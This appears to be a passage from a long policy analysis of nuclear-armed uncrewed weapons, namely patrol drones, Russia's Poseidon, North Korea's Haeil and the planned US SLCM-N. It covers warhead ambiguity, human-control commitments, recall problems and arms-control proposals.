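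Horowitz and colleagues note that if a one-way drone can circle before striking, a government could authorize its launch without yet authorizing a strike, so the launch would not necessarily mean that an attack was imminent. Acton's footnote on loitering cruise missiles also allows for a nuclear weapon in flight that nobody has decided to use.

Fuel limits how long that can last. A patrol drone that runs low can refuel or return to base, but a one-way drone has to attack or come down somewhere with a nuclear warhead aboard. Its government would face a self-imposed deadline, and an opponent who knew the drone's endurance could estimate that deadline.

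The opponent also has to decide whether to shoot, and destroying an uncrewed aircraft may seem fairly safe. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. A government that expected the same restraint might fire at a patrol drone more readily than at a bomber with people inside. If the drone turned out to be nuclear-armed, the government would have destroyed part of its opponent's nuclear arsenal by mistake.

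### Illustrative example: twenty identical drones

In a hypothetical example, a state has 20 identical drones in the air, 2 carrying nuclear weapons and 18 carrying conventional ones. Its opponent shoots down 5 at random.

The chance of hitting at least one of the two nuclear-armed drones is one minus the chance of missing both. Fifteen of the 20 drones survive, so the first nuclear-armed drone has a 15/20 chance of surviving. If it does, 14 of the other 19 drones also survive, so the second has a 14/19 chance.

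- Both survive: 15/20 × 14/19 ≈ 0.55
- At least one is shot down: 1 − 0.55 = 0.45

The opponent therefore has about a 45 percent chance of destroying a nuclear weapon, although only one drone in ten carries one.

Now suppose the opponent has an indicator, such as extra escorts or unusual radio traffic. It flags 90 percent of nuclear-armed drones and 10 percent of the others. On average it flags 1.8 of the 2 nuclear-armed drones (2 × 0.9) and 1.8 of the 18 conventional ones (18 × 0.1). The probability that a flagged drone is nuclear-armed is

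1.8 / (1.8 + 1.8) = 50 percent.

The indicator correctly classifies 90% of nuclear-armed drones and 90% of conventional ones. But there are so many more conventional drones to flag by mistake that a flagged drone is no more likely to be nuclear-armed than conventional.

The indicator is more useful for identifying drones that are not nuclear-armed. On average, 16.4 drones go unflagged and only 0.2 of those are nuclear-armed, so an unflagged drone has about a 1 percent chance of carrying a nuclear weapon. If the opponent shoots down 5 unflagged drones instead of 5 chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one nuclear weapon falls from 45 percent to about 6 percent.

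An opponent that wanted to destroy the nuclear weapons could use the same indicator. By shooting down every flagged drone, between three and four on average, it would destroy both nuclear-armed drones 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Shooting down five drones at random would destroy both only about 5 percent of the time. Making nuclear drones easier to recognize would therefore reduce the risk of accidental attacks on them but make deliberate attacks easier.

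The example leaves out several things that would matter in a real crisis:

- The opponent would not know that exactly 2 drones were nuclear-armed. With 1 in 20, a flagged drone would have a 32 percent chance of being nuclear-armed. With 5 in 20, the chance would be 75 percent.
- Air defenses don't choose at random or hit every time. They would usually fire at the nearest drones, and a careful owner would keep the nuclear-armed ones farther back.
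- The owner could mislead the opponent by giving conventional drones the same escorts and radio traffic.

A second observation would help only if it could reveal an error in the first. If another indicator, equally accurate and with independent errors, also flagged the drone, the probability that it was nuclear-armed would rise from 50 to 90 percent. But if a conventional drone had been flagged because of its escorts, another photograph of the same escorts would add no information.

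The calculation also gives only the chance that the shot would destroy a nuclear weapon. It omits the chance that the owner would then retaliate, which would depend on what each government believed the other had intended.

### Human control without a crew

Several nuclear-armed governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain promised in its 2022 policy on military AI to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. The same year, in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical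 to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement was narrower, because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not the actions that lead up to that decision or carry it out.

Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research center that Horowitz directs, published *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* in 2026. The paper observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The earlier promises are policy statements, which a later government can withdraw and no inspector checks.

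Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer agreement at their November 2026 talks in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In that account, the agreement covers military AI in general and does not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation. Requiring a human to be "involved" is also a weaker condition than requiring one to be in control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

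None of these promises would rule out a nuclear-armed patrol drone, because people on the ground could still choose the target and send the code that arms the weapon. The broader wording about "executing" a decision can't require a person to steer the weapon, because every existing ballistic missile would then break the promise.

A crew doesn't guarantee that a person made the decision, either. A bomber's pilots could carry out an order that a computer had generated. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, which *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes as semiautonomous, shows how far the decision can be separated from the vehicle. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a link to the country's leaders. If it didn't, it passed launch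 authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who made the final choice about whether to launch the uncrewed missiles.

How a patrol drone behaves when it loses contact would test these promises. If it flies home, people still decide whether to attack. But a drone set to attack after a long enough silence would act as though its government had been destroyed, even though a faulty antenna could cause the same silence. Its owner might argue that a person made the decision in advance by choosing that setting. The promises don't specify whether this counts as human control, and a government worried about a disarming first strike would have the strongest reason to claim that it does.

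It might also hope that automation would make its threats more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help in certain ways. Some read a vague threat, others an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, and others an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones. All three studies gave some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent.

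These experiments concerned automated launch decisions, so they do not show that removing a crew makes a threat more believable. Survey respondents also face none of the pressures of a real crisis. Still, the results suggest why a government might be tempted to deliberately give up some control. Automated threats may also have a drawback, because they made the public samples more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than vague threats did.

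Government talks may help more with lost drones than with automated decisions. At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). If a patrol drone drifted toward a border, its owner would need to tell the other side quickly that nobody had ordered an attack, and might have to admit that the drone was carrying a nuclear weapon. The military agreement could matter more here, because a channel limited to AI incidents might not cover a drone whose ordinary autopilot had failed.

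## Russia's Poseidon underwater drone

Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that Russia is developing to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Russian officials often describe it as a drone, but it would not return after launch, unlike the patrol drone that some analysts imagine. A crewed submarine would release it, and a small reactor would drive it toward a port or a group of ships, where its warhead would explode and destroy the vehicle. Poseidon is therefore a delivery vehicle, and the submarine is its launch platform.

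Covert Shores' *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, an article by the naval analyst H. I. Sutton, argues that Poseidon is much closer to a torpedo than to what the word "drone" has led people to imagine, a vehicle that scouts or creeps into a harbor to wait. If Russia wanted an uncrewed vehicle with nearly unlimited range for those jobs, it could launch one from a pier and save the cost of a huge submarine to carry it. The vehicle would also need thrusters and a buoyancy system to maneuver at low speed, and a leaked drawing suggests that Poseidon has no buoyancy system.

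President Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon as an answer to American missile defenses, which it would pass underneath. Horowitz and colleagues expect it to add little to Russia's ability to retaliate, because a torpedo can threaten only coastal targets, not missile silos or command bunkers inland.

### The payload in Putin's 2018 speech

Putin described the weapon in his annual address to parliament on March 1, 2018. He said that uncrewed underwater vehicles "can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads", according to the Kremlin's English transcript, reproduced in RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*. He listed coastal fortifications, infrastructure and "aircraft groups" (presumably aircraft carriers and their escorts) among the targets. He then said that tests of a new reactor had allowed Russia to begin developing a strategic weapon with "massive nuclear ordnance".

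The two statements may describe the same vehicle, which would make Poseidon dual-capable, or Putin may have been talking about Russia's underwater vehicles in general before turning to the nuclear one. His use of the plural suggests he meant the vehicles in general, but he went straight on to discuss the reactor for "this" vehicle, which suggests he meant Poseidon throughout. The public case for a conventional Poseidon rests largely on that one remark.

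A conventionally armed Poseidon would make little military sense. A submarine can carry only a few Poseidons, and according to TWZ's *Russia’s New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched* (2025), the newest carrier is expected to also have cruise missiles for attacking land targets and ships. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometers an hour is about six times as fast as Poseidon is reported to be, and firing one does not use up a reactor.

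Ships would be even harder to hit. A Poseidon fired from a submarine at an aircraft carrier 700 nautical miles away would take ten hours at 70 knots to reach the carrier's original position. By then, a carrier moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 300 nautical miles of that position. Poseidon would have to find it again, and a conventional warhead would have to explode against the hull or very close to it. A large nuclear warhead could sink or disable the carrier from much farther away, which is a reason to use one. Even a conventional Poseidon might contaminate a harbor when the explosion wrecked its reactor, so Russia could not count on the country it attacked to treat the attack as an ordinary conventional strike.

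### Reported size, speed and depth

Firm information about Poseidon is scarce. The figures below come mostly from Covert Shores' *Russian Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear-Powered Nuclear-Armed Autonomous Torpedo* and TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025), which rely on Russian media, satellite images and analysts' estimates.

| | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 to 24 meters | Estimates; satellite images suggest a test round of 18 to 19 meters |
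| Diameter | About 2 meters | Estimate |
| Weight | 110 tons | Russian media |
| Speed | 70 knots (130 km/h) | Reported; some analysts think it is slower |
| Operating depth | 1,000 meters or more | Reported |
| Range | 10,000 kilometers | Estimate |
| Warhead | 2 megatons | Reported; earlier reports said 100 megatons |

Some reports put Poseidon's speed at 100 knots or more. In January 2019 the Russian state news agency TASS attributed a speed of 200 kilometers an hour (108 knots) to supercavitation, in which a vehicle travels inside a bubble of gas to reduce drag. Covert Shores' *Poseidon Torpedo Supercavitation* rejects this explanation, partly because Poseidon's nose is too blunt. Poseidon also has a pump jet, but a supercavitating vehicle needs a rocket because a pump jet or propeller has no water to push against inside the bubble.

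After Poseidon's existence leaked in 2015, Russian media described a 100-megaton bomb that would send a radioactive tsunami over the coast. Later Russian reports put the yield at two megatons, which is still more than 130 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) cites calculations showing that an underwater nuclear explosion cannot produce such a tsunami.

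### Tests and submarines

Poseidon is more than a bluff. In 2007, when Russia had little money for any submarines, it launched a test submarine, the Sarov, with a weapons bay far larger than ordinary torpedoes need. The US government listed the weapon, then known as Status-6, among Russia's nuclear delivery systems in February 2018, a month before Putin's speech.

The most important test so far reportedly took place on October 28, 2025. Putin announced the next day that a submarine had released a Poseidon, which used its launch engine and then started its reactor and ran on it for some time. He said this was the first test to include both steps, but did not say how far the drone went. TWZ found no independent confirmation and few of the usual signs of a test, such as movements of support ships and NATO intelligence vessels, although six unidentified ships were near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic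 archipelago where Russia has tested many weapons.

Days later, on November 1, Russia launched the Khabarovsk, the first submarine it had built for Poseidon from the outset. Construction had begun in 2014, and the navy had expected the boat in 2020. The Khabarovsk left Severodvinsk for its first sea trials in the White Sea on August 16, 2026, according to The Barents Observer's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*. The article relies on Russian military bloggers because neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage. The submarine will join the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is building a facility for Poseidon.

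An older submarine, the Belgorod, has been in service since 2022 and can also carry Poseidon. TWZ reports that it has six Poseidon tubes, while The Insider reports four. The Barents Observer describes the Khabarovsk as the first of three boats and reports that work on the next, the Orenburg, began in 2025, but The Insider describes the Khabarovsk as the only boat of its design.

Russian statements in 2026 suggested that the weapon was nearly ready. *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство* (Петров, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster Vesti, quotes Putin telling sailors on July 26 that Poseidon was in its final stage and that Russia was moving to finish it and put it on combat duty. By late October, the newspaper Izvestia was writing as if this had happened. The headline of *Под шум боя* (Горбунов, 2026) presents Poseidon as a new underwater weapon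 the navy has gained.

That headline is weak evidence that Poseidon is operational. TASS reported in January 2023 that the first batch was finished, almost three years before the first claimed nuclear-powered run launched from a submarine. In August 2026 The Insider saw no confirmation that a deployable weapon existed, and Covert Shores expects it to enter service in 2027. Poseidon is best classed as a planned system in advanced testing, although one of its carriers is already in service.

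### Forty-one hours to New York

Poseidon would take much longer to reach its target than an intercontinental ballistic missile, which takes about half an hour. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that at 70 knots, Poseidon would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from Bear Island, on the western edge of the Barents Sea. Even from near Bermuda, the trip would take more than ten hours.

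These times come from dividing miles by knots, which works only for nautical miles. The distances appear to be in statute miles, which are shorter. For example, the calculation uses 750 miles for the distance from New York to Bermuda, which is roughly 660 nautical miles or 760 statute miles. Correcting for this shortens each journey by about 13 percent. But Sutton considers 60 knots a more realistic speed, which lengthens the journeys again.

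| Starting point | Distance used | 70 knots, if nautical miles | 70 knots, if statute miles | 60 knots, if statute miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark Strait | 2,900 miles | 41 hours | 36 hours | 42 hours |
| Bear Island | 4,000 miles | 57 hours | 50 hours | 58 hours |
| Near Bermuda | 750 miles | 11 hours | 9 hours | 11 hours |

The two corrections nearly cancel, so 41 and 57 hours remain reasonable estimates. Pacific crossings would take a similar time. Los Angeles is roughly 3,600 nautical miles from Kamchatka, where The Insider expects the Khabarovsk to be based, and a Poseidon travelling at 70 knots would cover that distance in about 51 hours.

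#### Recall and a ceasefire

Governments could start and finish a negotiation in that time. Suppose Russia launches a Poseidon from the Denmark Strait and agrees to a ceasefire with the United States 20 hours later. By then the vehicle has traveled 1,400 nautical miles. Unless Russia can stop it, it will reach New York and detonate its nuclear warhead 21 hours after the ceasefire.

No public evidence shows whether Russia could recall a Poseidon after launch. Seawater absorbs radio waves, and the very low frequencies that navies use to reach submarines penetrate only tens of meters. Extremely low frequencies reach a few hundred meters but carry very little information. A Poseidon at 1,000 meters would have to rise to receive a recall order, giving up some of the depth that protects it. Designers could program it to rise at set times, or to stop before the last stretch unless it had received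 a further message. The second design would let an enemy prevent retaliation by destroying the transmitters, as would a patrol drone that flies home when it loses contact.

Recalling Poseidon would also differ from recalling a bomber, which can fly home and land. The drone would probably have to disarm itself and sink, or wait for a ship to collect it. Either way, a reactor and a nuclear warhead would be left unattended in the Atlantic.

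If recall failed, Russia could tell the Americans where to look, but it would know only the planned route, not the vehicle's actual position. If the speed differed from the plan by 5 percent, the vehicle would be 70 nautical miles ahead of or behind its expected position after 20 hours. By sharing the route, Russian commanders would also risk showing a country they had been fighting hours before how to find other Poseidons.

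How much the delay matters depends on the kind of war. After a full exchange of missiles, the usual scenario for Poseidon, a two-day delay would hardly weaken the retaliation, and there might be no government left to recall the drone. The delay is most dangerous in a limited war that both sides still hope to stop. Horowitz and colleagues think Russia would be unlikely to use such a large warhead against a target on land in such a war, because it would invite retaliation in kind when Moscow wanted the fighting to end. They consider use against ships more plausible. Launching closer to the target would shorten the delay but bring the submarine closer to American defenses.

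#### Detecting a Poseidon without knowing its payload

Putin called the vehicle quiet, but Sutton doubts it. Covert Shores' *Killing KANYON* (Kanyon is NATO's name for the weapon) argues that Poseidon would rely on speed and depth rather than stealth to survive. Its speed and depth would also make it easy to distinguish from a submarine, so American sonar operators who detected one might identify it fairly quickly.

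Even if the United States detected a Poseidon, it could not tell whether the warhead was nuclear or conventional. Water would block most radiation from the warhead, and a detector that got close enough would pick up radiation from the reactor with either payload. If Russia announced that the vehicle was conventionally armed, the United States would have no way to check. Because mistaking a nuclear Poseidon for a conventional one could lead to the destruction of a city, American leaders would almost certainly treat every approaching Poseidon as nuclear. Russia would therefore gain little by building a conventional version.

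This is post-launch ambiguity, but leaders might have a day or two to respond, rather than the minutes that a missile in flight allows. They could question Moscow, try to sink the vehicle or start to evacuate the coast. They would also have less reason to fire back immediately, because one torpedo could not disarm the United States. But the extra time could also convince them that an explosion was coming, and they could retaliate before it happened.

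If, after launch, American leaders mistook a nuclear Poseidon for a conventional weapon, or for no weapon at all, they might lose hours they could have used to evacuate people from New York. Such a false negative hardly matters after a missile launch.

Poseidon would be difficult to sink with current weapons. A torpedo chasing it would probably be too slow, so Sutton suggests that aircraft drop networks of sensors and armed mines ahead of it, or that submarines fire long-range missiles carrying torpedoes. Most of these weapons don't exist yet. When the Soviet Union introduced the fast, deep-diving Alfa-class submarine during the Cold War, the United States and Britain took about 25 years to field the main countermeasures.

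### Autonomy and the claim of AI evasion

Poseidon has to navigate autonomously because its operators could seldom communicate with it at depth. Sutton suggests that it would also navigate without satellites, which would be an advantage if a war had already destroyed them. Ballistic missiles already navigate autonomously and without satellites.

A 2016 article in a Russian online newspaper suggested that Poseidon might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. Horowitz and colleagues consider the possible effects. If Russian leaders believed that their torpedoes would always get through, they might worry less about American missile defenses, but they might also be more willing to threaten a nuclear strike at sea.

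Sutton disputes the claim and expects Poseidon to take simple, fairly direct routes, because simple systems are more reliable. His argument is persuasive because Poseidon's speed and depth already make it hard to stop. Evasion also does not require recent AI, since a handwritten rule such as "turn away from an active sonar signal" would count as evasion.

Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that Poseidon could choose its own targets. It would not need that ability to attack a port, whose coordinates don't change. In the anti-ship role that Russian officials advertise, however, hitting a carrier that had moved 300 nautical miles would require either fresh orders or the ability to search for ships and home in on one. The vehicle's own noise at high speed would make it harder to listen for the right ship. If it homed in on a neutral convoy by mistake, its two-megaton warhead would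 make the error a nuclear attack on a country outside the war, whereas a similar error by a conventional torpedo, such as those DASH carried, might sink one ship.

### New START and nuclear-powered torpedoes

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, counted intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Poseidon is none of these, but under Article V a country that thought a new type of strategic weapon was appearing could bring it before the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the body that handled problems under the treaty.

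Vaddi and Acton (2020), in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, explain why raising Poseidon under Article V of New START would probably have achieved little. The United States and Russia would have had to agree that the treaty covered Poseidon, and then on how to apply its rules. Russia maintained that including the weapon would require an amendment. Article V would not have stopped Russia from deploying it while the two countries disagreed.

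The clause was never tested on a deployed Poseidon. Vaddi and Acton predicted that the weapon would not enter service while New START was in force, even with a five-year extension, and they seem to have been right. The treaty expired in February 2026, six months before the Khabarovsk first went to sea.

Vaddi and Acton proposed that a successor treaty include a new category, the nuclear-powered torpedo, which they defined as "an unmanned, undersea, nuclear-powered weapon-delivery vehicle". The treaty would limit deployed torpedoes, their launchers and their warheads together with ballistic missiles and bombers. Each torpedo would count whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional. They also wanted a stronger version of Article V, under which any new kind of strategic weapon would count automatically and the two countries would negotiate only the practical arrangements.

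If the limits counted every Poseidon, whatever its warhead, inspectors would not need a feature that distinguishes conventional ones, and Russia could not escape the limits by claiming that some were conventional. Russia would lose little, because it has little use for a conventional version.

The number of Poseidons would also be manageable. If the Belgorod and the Khabarovsk carried six each, the total of 12 would be under 2 percent of the 700 deployed missiles and bombers that New START allowed each side. Even the 32 that TASS reported in 2019, spread over four submarines, would be under 5 percent. Vaddi and Acton expected counting to be fairly easy because a dedicated submarine would carry the torpedoes, much as other submarines carry ballistic missiles. That description fits the Khabarovsk better than the Belgorod, which also carries a small submarine and other deep-sea vehicles. Published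 accounts differ on how many Poseidon tubes the Belgorod has, but an inspection could settle the number.

A reported seabed version would be harder to count. Covert Shores describes rumors of a variant called Skif that would wait on the sea floor until it received a launch order. The Seabed Arms Control Treaty, in force since 1972, bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but not conventional weapons, on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Russia could therefore use a conventional Poseidon as a legal excuse for a launcher that might hold a nuclear one. Under Vaddi and Acton's proposal, the vehicle would count whether it was nuclear or conventional, but the other side would first have to find it.

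### North Korea's Haeil

North Korea has announced an uncrewed underwater weapon smaller than Poseidon, the Haeil, whose name means "tsunami". State media revealed it in March 2023 and described it as a nuclear weapon for destroying ports and naval groups with a radioactive wave, as Russian commentators had claimed Poseidon could. The North Korean reports did not mention a conventional version. Covert Shores lists both the Haeil and a later model, the Haeil-2, as nuclear-armed.

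North Korean state media said the first publicized test vehicle cruised for 59 hours at depths of 80 to 150 meters before a test warhead exploded underwater. In April 2023, they reported that a Haeil-2 had traveled 1,000 kilometers in about 71 hours. Its average speed would have been under 8 knots, roughly a ninth of Poseidon's reported speed, which suggests it used a battery and a small motor rather than a reactor. State media claimed another test, of a model called the Haeil-5-23, in January 2024.

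South Korea's military judged in March 2023 that North Korea had probably exaggerated or fabricated its claims. Underwater journeys are difficult for outsiders to verify, and photographs of an explosion at sea do not show how far the vehicle traveled. The tests also do not show that North Korea has a nuclear warhead that fits the vehicle and works after days underwater. The Haeil is therefore best treated as an unproven weapon still under development.

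If North Korea's claims are true, the Haeil would have the same timing problem as Poseidon, even over a much shorter distance. Busan, South Korea's largest port, is roughly 500 kilometers by sea from Wonsan on North Korea's east coast. The journey would take about 36 hours at the Haeil-2's claimed average speed, nearly as long as Poseidon's from the Denmark Strait to New York. The Haeil would be easier to reach by radio and to attack than Poseidon because it would travel at shallow depths, but a slow electric motor might make it quieter and harder to find.

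The Haeil's warhead remains ambiguous even though the vehicle is presented as nuclear only. North Korea says it has tested the same vehicle with non-nuclear warheads, so a South Korean crew that detected a Haeil during an exercise could mistake a test for an attack. Vaddi and Acton's rule would not cover the Haeil even if North Korea joined such a treaty, because their definition applies only to vehicles with nuclear propulsion.

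## The US nuclear cruise missile and uncrewed warships

The US Navy has fired more than 2,000 conventional Tomahawk cruise missiles in combat since 1991, whereas a conventional Poseidon may never exist. The Navy now plans to put a nuclear cruise missile on submarines that also carry Tomahawks. It is also developing uncrewed ships that could carry launchers big enough for a Tomahawk. No published plan puts the nuclear missile on an uncrewed ship, but an opponent could not verify its absence by looking at a closed launcher.

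### From the nuclear Tomahawk to the SLCM-N

The Navy first deployed a nuclear Tomahawk, the TLAM-N, in the mid-1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2024) gives its range as 2,500 kilometers and notes that US-Soviet arms control agreements did not limit it. Surface ships and attack submarines carried it alongside conventional Tomahawks and could fire both from the same launchers. Counting a destroyer's launch tubes therefore did not show how many held nuclear weapons.

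In September 1991, as the Cold War ended, President George H. W. Bush announced that the Navy would remove all tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for use in a regional war) from its ships, submarines and aircraft. Bush wanted the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals eight days later. By mid-1992 the Navy had brought the TLAM-Ns ashore and ended the nuclear mission of its surface ships, but it kept the option of putting the missiles back on attack submarines.

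The Obama administration decided in 2010 to retire the nuclear cruise missile, calling it redundant because the United States could send other nuclear weapons to support its allies. The Navy finished retiring it in 2013. Some allies openly expressed concern at the time, according to *A New Strategic Review for a New Age* (2025) from NIPP, a research institute that favors a stronger nuclear force.

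The first Trump administration reversed course in 2018 and proposed a successor, the SLCM-N. The New America study *Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy* (Nelson and Kvaratskhelia, 2026) attributes the decision to China's nuclear expansion and Russia's roughly ten-to-one lead in tactical nuclear weapons. The administration feared that either country might use one or two small nuclear weapons in a regional war, expecting the United States to have no proportionate reply. As a quicker remedy, it also put a low-yield warhead, the W76-2, on some of the Trident ballistic missiles that American submarines already carried.

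The Biden administration decided that the W76-2 was enough and tried to cancel the SLCM-N in 2022. Congress kept paying for it and in December 2023 passed a law requiring the missile to be in service by September 30, 2034. A 2025 law provided $2 billion for the missile and $400 million for its warhead.

#### Schedule, warhead and submarines

In April 2026 Admiral Wolfe, who is in charge of the program, promised Congress a limited number of missiles by September 30, 2032, and reported that the program was on track for the 2034 deadline (Wolfe, 2026, *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). The warhead will come from the W80 family, which the TLAM-N also used. The Navy is fitting the missile to Virginia-class attack submarines, the only vessels that Wolfe named.

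The missile does not have a final design yet. On September 23, 2026, the Navy awarded three prototype agreements for the missile and two for its canister, with work due by the end of 2027, according to Naval Today's *US Navy picks companies for nuclear-armed cruise missile prototypes* (2026). Raytheon, which received one of the missile agreements, described the weapon as submarine-launched in its November announcement, carried in Naval News' *U.S. Navy Taps Raytheon to Advance SLCM-N Nuclear Cruise Missile* (2026).

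There is also a much vaguer plan for surface ships. In December 2025 President Trump announced 20 to 25 new battleships and said the first, the USS Defiant, would carry the SLCM-N. Wolfe did not mention the battleships in his testimony four months later.

The program could still be canceled. After the November 2026 elections, Mauroni (2026), a writer on nuclear policy, predicted in *A Fairwell to the Nuclear Sea-Launched Cruise Missile* that the incoming Democratic Congress would probably end it. Mauroni plainly hoped for that outcome.

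### Neither confirming nor denying

The United States does not reveal which of its ships carry nuclear weapons. A Department of Defense instruction, in a copy archived in 2016, requires officials who are asked where nuclear weapons are to "neither confirm nor deny the presence or absence of nuclear weapons" at any location, even if the answer is obvious. If asked about ships that could carry them, officials may say that the general policy is not to deploy nuclear weapons on surface ships, attack submarines or aircraft, but they may not discuss any particular ship.

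The policy has to cover ships without nuclear weapons, because otherwise refusing to comment on a ship would reveal that it carried them. If the Navy said that nine of ten submarines in the Pacific had no nuclear weapons and refused to discuss the tenth, an adversary would know to track the tenth.

Allies have sometimes objected to the US policy of not saying whether a ship carries nuclear weapons. In 1985 New Zealand, which had decided to keep nuclear weapons out of its ports, turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan. The ship could fire the nuclear version of the ASROC anti-submarine rocket, and the US government would not say whether it had any aboard. The United States suspended its defense commitments to New Zealand the following year.

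The policy had an odd result after 1992. The government had said publicly that its surface ships and attack submarines carried no nuclear weapons, yet a 2006 Navy instruction quoted by Aftergood (2006) forbade sailors to reveal anything about the weapons' "presence or absence" on a specific ship. The Federation of American Scientists' *Navy Personnel Ordered Not To Discuss Public Nuclear Policy* explains that the Navy updated the rule to cover four submarines it was converting from nuclear ballistic missiles to conventional weapons. These submarines were especially easy to mistake for their nuclear-armed sister ships.

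The general statement removed most of the doubt that the refusal to discuss individual ships would have created. The SLCM-N would bring that doubt back for attack submarines. *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (Larsen and Wirtz, 2025) asks whether the Navy should change its public language now that the policy of keeping nuclear weapons off these vessels seems likely to end. *Deterrence Dynamics and Operational Requirements* (Wirtz, 2025), an analysis for the Navy, examines how decisions about buying, deploying and using the missile would affect what the Navy can credibly say. It recommends updating the Navy's language and aligning it with the Pentagon's.

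#### How a few missiles cast doubt on many

Suppose the Navy has 24 Virginia-class submarines and puts SLCM-Ns on four of them. The other 20 carry only conventional weapons, but the Navy will not say which submarines have the nuclear missiles. An opponent that finds any of the 24 has to consider that it may carry nuclear weapons, and if the opponent sinks it, it may have destroyed part of the American nuclear arsenal.

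The opponent would have some clues about whether an attack submarine had the missile. Wolfe testified that the Navy will store and load the missiles at its Strategic Weapons Facilities in Kings Bay, Georgia, and Bangor, Washington. Satellites can watch both bases. A submarine that never stopped at either would be unlikely to have the missile, though one that did stop there might have had another reason.

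The doubt would also extend to missiles in flight if the new missile looks like a Tomahawk on radar. The president would have to order the use of nuclear warheads, so if there were a 1 percent chance of such an order, the chance that an attack included a nuclear missile would be at most 1 percent, whether it had 5 missiles or 50. An opponent that instead gave each missile in a 50-missile attack an independent 1 percent chance of being nuclear would overestimate the risk, putting the chance of at least one nuclear warhead at 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent.

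The Tomahawk's history also points toward the lower figure. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Navy fired nearly 300 conventional Tomahawks at Iraq while the nuclear version was still in service, and no nuclear crisis followed. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so this is weak evidence of how China would react to Tomahawks landing near its missile bases. The danger has been publicized in China, where the state-run Global Times put the risk of misjudging a nuclear attack in the headline of a December 2026 report on Raytheon's agreement.

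An opponent would also have little time to respond mistakenly to a cruise missile in flight. Ground radar can detect a missile flying at 50 meters only from about 45 kilometers away, a distance the missile covers in about three minutes at 880 kilometers an hour. Radar aircraft could detect it earlier. Uncertainty about the ship or submarine that might launch the missile lasts longer, because the vessel could be near an opponent's coast for weeks.

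### Uncrewed ships with Tomahawk-size launchers

A surface ship usually can't avoid that scrutiny by staying hidden, as a submarine can. The Navy originally planned a Large Unmanned Surface Vessel of 1,000 to 2,000 tons with 16 to 32 missile cells, compared with 90 or more on a destroyer. It would have carried extra missiles for crewed warships and been cheap enough to risk in dangerous waters. In 2025 the Navy turned to smaller designs that carry their payloads in standard shipping containers.

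Such a vessel could fire a Tomahawk-size missile from two kinds of launcher. The Mk 41, used on American destroyers, is a block of vertical cells built into the hull. The Mk 70 packs four similar cells into a 40-foot container, which sits on deck and tilts upward to fire. A fixed launcher at least shows that a ship is armed, but a closed container could hold missiles, sensors or supplies. An opponent may therefore not know whether the ship carries missiles, let alone what kind.

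In September 2021 the Pentagon released video of a Navy test in which the uncrewed ship Ranger fired an SM-6, a missile about as long and heavy as a Tomahawk, from a container on its deck. The test showed that an uncrewed ship could launch a missile of that size, but it did not involve a Tomahawk or a nuclear weapon.

More recent tests have used much smaller vessels or weapons. During the 2026 Rim of the Pacific naval exercise, an uncrewed Saildrone Surveyor fired two Joint Air-to-Ground Missiles off Hawaii, according to Seapower Magazine's *Saildrone and Lockheed Martin Demonstrate Missile Launch from Saildrone USV* (2026). Each missile weighs about 50 kilograms, roughly a thirtieth as much as a Tomahawk. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) describes a July exercise with an even smaller craft, a 16-foot reconnaissance boat.

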